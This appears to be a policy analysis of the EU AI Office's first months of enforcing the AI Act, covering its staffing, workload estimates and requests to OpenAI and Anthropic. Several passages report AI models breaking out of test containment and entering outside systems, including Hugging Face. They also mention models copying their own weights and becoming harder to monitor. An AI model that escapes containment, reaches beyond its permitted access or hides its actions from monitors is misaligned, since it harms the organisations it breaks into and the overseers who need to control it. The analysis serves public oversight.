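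CEPS raised another obstacle, which neither new staff nor EU law can remove. It argued that the shutdown of Fable 5, another Anthropic model, showed that the US government could cut off Europe's access overnight. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that US export controls had forced the withdrawal of a model based on Mythos, probably the same episode. If the Commission demanded access to a model under such controls, the company might have to break either EU or US law.

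### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. On 26 August, Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

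| | Safety and security | Copyright and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models, without a published number or names | More than 30 companies |
| Reason for choosing them | They build the most capable models | They had not published the summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright |
| Subjects | Theft of models, outside evaluators, monitoring of use | How the company complies with EU copyright rules |

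Some companies may have received questions on both subjects, so the total number of recipients is unclear. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. A company's absence from the list could therefore mean that it had cooperated well.

The security questions covered computer networks and the physical protection of infrastructure. Virkkunen said the main concern was how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. An AI could do this by copying its own weights to an outside server. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the scientific panel in October that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

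The Commission asked how much access companies give external testers, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company can truthfully reply simply that it monitors use, so the Commission would learn more by asking what share of conversations its filters scan, how many alarms employees review and whether any customers are exempt.

The copyright requests needed much less technical work. An official can check in minutes whether a company has published its training summary, although it is harder to judge whether the summary is complete. The figure of more than 30 companies is therefore a poor measure of how much technical work the AI safety unit had done by August.

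The AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information". The word "simple" probably refers to their legal form. Under EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for ignoring a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. Euractiv describes a similar procedure here. If a company does not reply, the Commission can issue a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission did not announce the deadlines for the August round.

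Mätzler found the request more complicated than its title suggested. Supervision before August had been "very cooperative", but the AI Office now expected providers to have used that time to check whether their models fell under the rules, write the documentation, appoint a representative in the EU, and either sign the code of practice or find another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

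One of Mätzler's headings reads "The AI Office has done its homework". This praise is useful evidence because Mätzler works for the companies under supervision, but a firm that helps providers with compliance also has a commercial reason to portray the regulator as demanding. Even if the praise is fair, it covers only the office's questions and doesn't show how well the office can judge the answers.

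The AI Office's own staff probably wrote the August requests, since the Commission credits the panel only with questions in its later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and has not mentioned any contractor. The staff had a year of technical dialogues to draw on, and their drafting showed no obvious shortage of expertise. A shortage is more likely to have appeared when the answers arrived, because the same two units, with about 70 people in total, had to read them while taking on the supervision of AI systems.

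### The inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained to The Next Web about OpenAI's incident: "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI also informed the AI Office, so his complaint may apply more to Parliament than to the regulator.

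Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarised. This is one of the few public signs of staff assessing technical evidence and finding it incomplete, though it is unclear what they thought was missing.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October, the day of the panel's special meeting. Panel members contributed their questions after that meeting, so the AI Office probably wrote the first version alone. The panel's questions match the additional ones that Uuk reported in November, which suggests that the members helped mainly with a second round. Together, the questions required several kinds of technical judgement.

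| Subject of the question | What someone reading the answer has to judge |
|---|---|
| Every case in which a model breached containment | Whether the company's definition of a breach leaves out smaller escapes, or ones that its monitoring missed |
| Effects on the EU | Whether the logs are complete enough to trace every affected server and customer |
| Changes to risk assessment, security and safety | Whether the changes would have stopped the earlier break-ins |
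| Reports that new models are harder to monitor | Whether the company's monitoring still catches a model that hides what it is doing |

Most of the evidence needed to check the companies' answers is held only by the companies themselves. If a company reports four breaches, for example, a reader cannot rule out a fifth without examining the company's logs. Since panel members may not get to see the replies, the AI Office's own specialists must do most of the checking.

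OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission's requests by 4 December, at most about eight weeks after the requests were first reported. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The replies are confidential.

Bloomberg also reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the Commission has not confirmed the report. In an investigation, the Commission could interview company employees, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Interviews would help with questions that are hard to answer from documents, such as whether engineers had warned that a test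 environment was insecure.

Although the Act exempts research, the people who spoke to Bloomberg also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To prove that in a legal case, the Commission would need expert evidence of what careful containment looked like in the summer of 2026, and it would have to win the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing.

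More than two months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the reports of formal requests about the incidents. A lack of people qualified to read the disclosure may have contributed, but the delay has other possible explanations. The Commission had said it preferred dialogue to using its formal powers, and it also had to consider whether the Act applied.

### Why there has been no evaluation

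On 11 September, Regnier told AI companies it was "high time" to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission has not announced any step towards a recall since.

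The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk, even if the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic show that their containment was poor.

The law's scope partly explains the lack of an evaluation. The research exemption makes it risky to evaluate a model that a company has used only internally, because the company could challenge the demand for access. According to Cornelißen, the Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, which matters because the Act clearly covers models on the EU market. But the exemption does not prevent the Commission from evaluating a commercial model, such as the released version of OpenAI's Sol, so legal doubt cannot explain why it has announced no evaluation at all.

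Staffing is a plausible reason for the four months without an evaluation, though there is no direct proof. Evaluating a model's ability to escape would require people who can build a realistic test environment and run an agent in it safely. No supplier is publicly known for the AI Office's contracts on cyber offence and loss of control. If those contracts started late, the office lacked outside help on the risks that the summer's incidents raised. Other steps, such as consulting the AI Board and drafting the access decision, also take time, so the delay would not be surprising even for a well-staffed regulator.

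Uuk summarised an open letter to the European Council from three AI policy and safety groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups asked the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The autumn inquiries support this argument, since the Commission asked two companies to count their own failures.

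Politics is the hardest factor to measure. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. According to the *New York Times* report that Uuk summarised, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, and were weighing the economic and geopolitical downsides if other countries did not follow. But Soares reported that in July the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its digital markets rules, so fear of the US reaction does not always stop it. Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, noted that the EU's data protection board and fundamental rights agency had called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

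The choice of priorities is also political. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who later became a co-chair of the Advisory Forum, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not devote its enforcement resources solely to cyberattacks and loss of control. She thought that headlines should not drive enforcement and that the Commission should also ask whether companies had considered fundamental rights. The main subjects of the August requests were security and copyright. After the break-ins, the Commission's best-known inquiries concerned loss of control. The safety unit has about 40 people, and specialists assigned to those cases have less time to work on discrimination or manipulation.

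### Well equipped or behind

Virkkunen defended the EU's position on 9 October, the day she met the panel. "We in Europe are well equipped", she said of the safety and security of very capable models, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She cited the AI Act, which she said covers "the whole life cycle" of these models. She also mentioned the guidance companies would receive and the 60-member panel's expertise.

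Axel Voss had been much more critical shortly before. In a podcast that Uuk reported on 6 October, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology. Voss belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition politics. But he has campaigned for a larger AI Office for years, and in May he and four other members of Parliament warned the Commission in writing that its resources did not match its tasks.

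Virkkunen and Voss were partly talking about different things. Virkkunen's claim was mainly about legal powers, and it is strongest for models on the EU market. For models in testing, it depends on the life-cycle argument, which lawyers dispute. Voss was talking about how quickly and effectively the Commission uses its powers. He had also told Bertuzzi in August that, given its "lack of capacities", the AI Office should avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the Commission's enforcers of platform rules.

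The Commission's first months partly support each of them. It sent its first requests within three weeks, rejected incomplete documents and used the panel's questions, which is a reasonable start for a new regulator. But the AI Office had not publicly tested any model under its new powers, even though Virkkunen expected more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, according to Uuk. Evaluating a commercial model would test her claim better than another round of questions, because the AI Office would have to produce its own technical evidence.

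## Whether the AI Office has enough expertise

Axel Voss called the AI Office "massively understaffed" in December 2024, and critics have repeated the charge since it gained its enforcement powers. A headcount cannot settle the matter, because 40 people may be plenty for one style of supervision and far too few for another. The case for hiring more specialists depends on four claims:

1. The office's legal tasks take more specialist time than its staff have.
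2. Contractors and the scientific panel cannot make up the difference.
3. New posts would bring in people with the missing skills.
4. Enforcement is limited by a lack of staff, more than by a lack of access, legal scope or political will.

### How much work the law creates

The AI Act largely lets the Commission decide how much checking to do. Providers must assess their models, but Article 92 allows but does not require the Commission to run its own evaluation. The Commission's figure of 53 full-time equivalents leaves out the evaluation of general-purpose models, so it cannot be used to judge staffing for this work.

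An estimate for those models has to rely on assumptions, including the number of providers with systemic-risk models. Transformer counted 27 signatories of the code of practice in September 2025, but some of them probably make only smaller models, and some developers of large models may not have signed. Twelve providers is a reasonable guess. The other values are also guesses, except for the unit's size of about 40.

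| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of models with systemic risk | 12 | Fewer than half the signatories |
| Safety reports | 2 per provider a year | One new model and one major update |
| Review of one report | 1.5 staff-months | Three specialists for about two weeks |
| Dialogue and incidents | 2 staff-months per provider a year | One specialist for a day a week |
| Formal investigations | 2 a year, 30 staff-months each | Five specialists for six months |
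| One model evaluation | 24 staff-months | Eight specialists for three months |
| Specialists in the AI safety unit | 30 of about 40 | Virkkunen said only "the majority" |
| Working time | 10 months a year | Holidays, illness and training take the rest |
| Time for casework | Two-thirds | Contracts, the panel, guidance and management take the rest |

Thirty specialists working ten months a year provide 300 staff-months, of which 200 are available for casework. Reports take 36 of those, dialogue and incidents 24, and investigations 60, which leaves at most 80 for evaluating models.

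| Evaluations a year | Casework needed | Compared with 200 available | Specialists to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 spare | None |
| 3 | 192 | 8 spare | None |
| 6 | 264 | 64 short | About 10 |
| 12 | 408 | 208 short | About 31 |
| 24 | 696 | 496 short | About 74 |

On these assumptions, the unit could manage about three evaluations a year. It would need twice as many specialists as it has to evaluate one model from every provider each year.

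The number of providers matters less than the number of evaluations or specialists. The unit would have time for four evaluations with eight providers, and one or two with 20. If Virkkunen's majority means only 21 specialists, the unit has 140 staff-months for casework, which is too little to complete one evaluation.

The depth of each evaluation matters just as much. The UK's AI Security Institute published thorough tests of Mythos's cyber capabilities within six days, according to an analysis by Farrell reported in the EU AI Act Newsletter. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network without human help. The institute could work this fast because it already had the simulation and its results did not have to support a fine. If the AI Office reused existing tests and needed only eight staff-months per evaluation, 12 evaluations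 would bring the total to 216 staff-months, slightly more than it has.

Yearly totals also don't show how much work can arrive at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported break-ins by their models within a few months of each other in 2026, and two simultaneous evaluations would occupy 16 of the 30 specialists. Specialists also can't always replace one another. If only four people in the unit understand biological risks, the unit has to delay an evaluation that needs eight such people or bring in outsiders.

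The estimate therefore supports the first claim only if the unit is expected to check each leading company's main safety claims independently every year, which it does not have time to do. It can probably read what these companies write and pursue a couple of cases. Supervising AI systems makes the shortage worse until the new posts are filled, because every five specialists who move to that work reduce the unit's capacity by more than one evaluation a year.

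### The targets of 200 and 160

Voss wanted the compliance and safety units to have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. At the end of July 2026, they had 72. Voss took his number from the Commission's plans for the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, rather than calculating it from the workload. Virkkunen had promised that the DSA enforcement team would reach 200 staff by the end of 2025, and Voss asked for the same ambition on AI.

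He gave two further reasons. The first was that the most advanced models would need most of the staff, because the office has to cover every systemic risk, the market and the law as fast as the technology changes. The second was that work had been delayed. Companies had waited months for a template for describing their training data, and the Commission had opened a consultation on banned uses of AI only three months before the bans applied. These delays are fair evidence of an overstretched office, but weak evidence of a shortage of evaluators, because lawyers and policy officers could have prevented most of them.

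The other target, 160 people by 2030, was requested by eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts in an open letter to the Commission, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website from 8 September. AI Founders compares the 160 with the current team of 36, which is the size of the AI safety unit. The target can hardly be for the whole office, which already had 145 staff. It might cover both enforcement units, because news reports have often described the 36 as the entire enforcement team.

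AI Founders is weak evidence for the details. It does not name the think tanks, and it wrongly reports that the Act bans high-risk AI applications, when the Act regulates most of these and bans only certain practices. Uuk summarised an open letter to the European Council in November, but this is probably a different letter, since it came from three organisations and went to another institution. Its signatories include two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk's summary mentions no staffing target.

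The workload estimate roughly indicates what meeting each target would achieve, assuming that three-quarters of the safety unit's staff are specialists and that the two units keep their present proportions.

| Target | Staff in the safety unit | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present size | About 40 | 3 |
| 200 in both units | About 106 | 17 |
| 160 in both units | About 84 | 12 |
| 160 in the safety unit | 160 | 28 |

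A target of 160 staff across both units would allow about one full evaluation per provider each year, which is a sensible goal. The same number in the safety unit alone would allow more than two per provider. That is harder to justify unless evaluations take much more than 24 staff-months or the number of leading developers grows.

AI Founders expects enforcement to remain selective and driven by complaints while the team is this small, and to become systematic once it reaches even half of the 160. The estimate gives a similar figure, since a safety unit of about 80 could carry out one evaluation per provider. But AI Founders is warning Czech companies that use AI in healthcare, recruitment and law. National authorities supervise most of those systems, so hiring in Brussels would change little for these companies.

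### Comparisons with London and the platform regulators

In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. The AI Office's AI safety unit has between 21 and 40 technical staff, so the institute had two to four times as many. Voss instead compared everyone at the institute (then more than 150 people) with the 30 or so people implementing the AI Act in claiming that Britain had "five times the capacity of the EU".

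The institute also started with more than twice as much money, £100 million compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The British sum was starting money, not a yearly budget, so the ratio is a poor guide to what each body spends now.

The two bodies do similar technical work when they test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but their jobs otherwise differ a good deal. The institute has no law to enforce, so its researchers can choose what to study and don't have to review compliance reports or defend a method before a court. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute acknowledged to Transformer that many of them may work only on advanced models and outside any regulatory setting, but he still found it hard to see why the AI Office was "much less ambitious". (Transformer discloses that his employer is a donor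 to its publisher.) The British figures show that a European government can build a large technical team in two years, but not that a regulator needs 90 such people, since it can use published research.

The DSA team is closer to the AI Office in one respect, because it enforces an EU law from within the same Commission department. But Voss's comparison uses the 200 staff the Commission promised for the end of 2025, and platform supervision requires different skills. DSA officials examine how a service recommends content or protects minors, usually without needing to run dangerous experiments on a model. The comparison is better evidence of the Commission's priorities, since in late 2024 the Commission planned to have 200 people working on platforms while about 30 worked on the AI Act.

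The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) now overlap because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarised, sees the DSA as the main framework for risks from the chatbot's design and use, such as those to elections and minors. The DSA does not govern how companies build or train models, so the AI Office still has to cover that. Some of the DSA team's work could reduce the AI Office's work on sociotechnical risks.

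### What outsiders can take over

Contractors could do a large part of the evaluations. If they supplied half the labour for 12 evaluations a year, the AI safety unit would be about ten specialists short instead of 31. The contractors would have to provide 144 staff-months, or a little over 14 years of work. At the €101,000 a year that the Commission budgets for an external employee, this would cost about €1.5 million, half the yearly value of the AI safety tender. Contractors charge more than a salary, and the tender also has to pay for workshops and new tests, but the sum is affordable.

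Outside experts are much less useful for the 120 staff-months of reports, dialogue and investigations. A specialist who reads a company's confidential reply has to remember what the company said six months earlier, and the Commission's lawyers need the same person available when the company contests a finding. The office could buy occasional advice on this work, but handing over all of it would be risky.

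The scientific panel could add about 40 staff-months if every member worked 15 paid days a year, which is less than two evaluations require. National authorities are unlikely to lend the AI Office many people. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner told a 2025 conference at George Washington University that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paying companies. He also expected even financially healthy countries to hesitate to act against AI companies they were investing in. National regulators may therefore end up asking Brussels for expertise.

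Outsiders can therefore fill some of the gap in evaluations, but they mostly cannot fill it in other work. Contractors can supply half a test team only if the Commission has signed suitable contracts for all the main risks, but it has named suppliers for just three of the six lots.

### Whether new posts would bring in specialists

Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface says Europe has few AI experts. If so, extra posts at the AI Office could stay empty or go to people without the skills the office needs.

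Petropoulos and Reddel also called talent the "number one bottleneck" in 2024, but they were more hopeful about it. Within three months of its founding, the UK institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. Its American counterpart soon recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, to run its AI safety work. Both institutes had made hiring people with such experience a formal measure of their performance. Fifty years could mean ten people with five years each, so a regulator does not need to recruit a large part of the industry. It needs a few people whom others want to work with. The AI Office left its two most senior posts for such people empty for well over a year.

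The office has shown that it can hire, recruiting 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The Commission expects to fill about 40 posts during 2027. If half went to technical specialists in the safety unit, the unit would have 50 specialists and could run about nine evaluations a year instead of three. The full increase would take more than a year, because new staff have to learn the procedures and experienced colleagues have to train them.

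Larger targets would be hard to meet at the recent pace of recruitment. To reach 160 staff by the end of 2030, the safety unit would need a net gain of almost 30 people a year. The whole AI Office, including administrators and policy staff, grew by about 38 a year between December 2024 and July 2026. The unit would also have to replace the contract agents from the 2024 recruitment rounds, who reach their six-year limit in 2030.

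The expertise of new staff matters as well as their number. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that officials need to understand the details of training and deployment to set computing thresholds or decide what auditors must be able to check. Machine learning graduates can learn much of this at the AI Office, particularly by working alongside contractors. Experience of how a frontier company runs its own tests is harder to gain outside such a company, and the Commission's pay makes it hard to hire people who have it.

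Adding posts would therefore bring in more technical staff, but slowly, and probably few of them would have experience with frontier AI. A faster hiring procedure might help as much as ten more posts.

### What else limits enforcement

The *New York Times* report that Uuk summarised in October gave several reasons for slow enforcement, including tight staffing and budgets, fears about European competitiveness, and the Act's exemption for tests before release. These causes are difficult to separate. One way to try is to imagine that the safety unit had 40 more specialists when its powers began in August 2026.

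Additional technical staff could have read the companies' replies faster and might have evaluated a commercial model by December. They could not have obtained Mythos for the EU in the spring, when the Commission had no right to demand it. They also could not have settled whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, or decided for Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners whether tougher regulation was worth its economic and diplomatic drawbacks.

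Hiring better evaluators may also improve the EU's access to models. The UK institute tested Mythos quickly without any legal right to it, and Farrell notes that the institute's approach relies on the goodwill of companies. A company may be more willing to share a model with a team that can find faults its own staff have missed. But it may also share more freely with the institute because the institute cannot fine it. Farrell recommends combining British-style technical expertise with the EU's legal powers. The AI Office would then have to persuade companies that cooperation is in their interest even though it can punish them.

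The EU has shown some political will. McNeil reported that it fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before the AI powers took effect, although earlier fines had irritated President Donald Trump. The Commission also hopes that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make Washington more open to global AI rules, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarised. This might make commissioners less afraid of American retaliation, though von der Leyen said discussions with Congress would take time.

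According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School argues that the office will shape how seriously companies take the EU through its early choices about which cases to pursue first, how to treat signatories of the code, and how to use dialogue. These choices don't require many staff. One thorough evaluation of a widely used model would probably impress providers more than advertising a dozen new jobs, and the unit has time to do one, according to the workload estimate.

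The claim that staff shortages limit enforcement is therefore strongest for routine testing of models on the market. For unreleased models, the law is the first obstacle. For a recall or a large fine, the commissioners' willingness to act may matter more than staffing or the law.

### The Commission's case for a small core

The European Commission presents its model as a permanent office with outside scientific support. Its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* cites the scientific panel and the lead scientific adviser. It also says that effective enforcement depends in part on member states giving their national authorities enough resources.

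A good argument for this arrangement is that the skills needed to test frontier models change quickly. A specialist hired as a permanent official for one method may have little to do when it becomes obsolete, whereas a contract can end. The Commission also avoids competing for full-time staff with companies that pay many times more, because a professor or nonprofit researcher can help for a few weeks without giving up another job.

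The AI Office still needs enough in-house specialists to supervise the contractors. In the workload estimate, a team of 40 specialists could handle 12 evaluations a year if contractors did half the work. That implies a safety unit of about 53 people, roughly 13 more than now, and the recruitment planned for 2027 could provide them. So the Commission's model could work without 160 staff in the safety unit. But most of the new posts in that unit would have to be technical, and the specialists could not be diverted to supervising AI systems. The Commission has not promised to meet either condition.

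### Dividing the office

Petropoulos and Reddel questioned whether one organisation should promote AI, regulate it and study its safety, since many of these aims conflict. They suggested that if the Commission's rules kept the AI Office from seeking outside scientists, it might have to concentrate on regulation. A new institution, the "CERN for AI" that von der Leyen proposed in July 2024, could then take over fostering AI in Europe. The name refers to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together.

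Splitting the AI Office would give the regulator a clearer purpose, because its head would no longer have to promote European AI companies while supervising some of them. A new laboratory building advanced models could also train Europeans whom the regulator will later need. But supervision would stay in the Commission under the same pay scales, and the laboratory would compete with the regulator for the same scarce researchers. The laboratory would help the AI Office's evaluators only if the two bodies agreed to share staff, as the office does with the Joint Research Centre.

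In February 2024, Roberto Viola, the head of DG CNECT, said that the Commission had offered to house the AI Office to allow for synergies with its platform and digital markets rules (ERA Portal Austria, 2024). ChatGPT's designation under the DSA has since made that argument more concrete, because two teams in the same department now supervise the same product and its underlying model. However, Böswald recommends that the teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix, which suggests that sharing a department has not been enough to coordinate their work.

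### The case for light enforcement

The Commission prefers dialogue to its formal powers, and the Future of Life Institute reported that in June 2026 it expected its dialogues with companies to intensify after August. Dialogue is useful because companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, and engineers may speak openly about a weakness if they do not expect their words to be used to justify a fine. Dialogue can also be faster, since a company can fix a problem within days, while a formal investigation may take a year.

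The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter to EU heads of government, makes a broader case for lighter rules, and the first of its five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation". The 59 European entrepreneurs, scientists and other technology leaders who signed it in October 2026 include the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs, Lovable and DeepL. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*, they want a dedicated AI budget for 2028–2034 and a "28th regime", a single set of company rules that firms could choose instead of national ones.

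None of the letter's five priorities mentions the AI Office, and its general complaint applies only weakly to the office's evaluators. The complaint concerns rules that burden thousands of small companies, while the evaluators test about a dozen developers of the largest models, most of them American or Chinese. Voss argued that when these models lack transparency, the burden shifts to European companies that build on them, so stricter supervision could help some of the firms the letter represents. The three groups behind the November letter to the European Council also expect full enforcement to benefit European companies. Both arguments would be weaker if providers responded by releasing their best models later in Europe.

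The letter may affect the AI Office more through its funding. The54 warns that whatever EU leaders leave out of the 2028–2034 budget "will not exist before 2035". The same budget negotiations will decide whether the office can keep the staff it hires in 2027. Supervisors and companies are therefore asking for funds at the same time.

Light enforcement would also reduce the number of staff the office needs. Without evaluations or formal investigations, the workload estimate falls to 60 staff-months a year, which nine specialists could handle. A unit of 40 would then be more than large enough if companies gave full and accurate answers. The AI Office did not get such answers in its dialogue with OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, and had to send formal requests.
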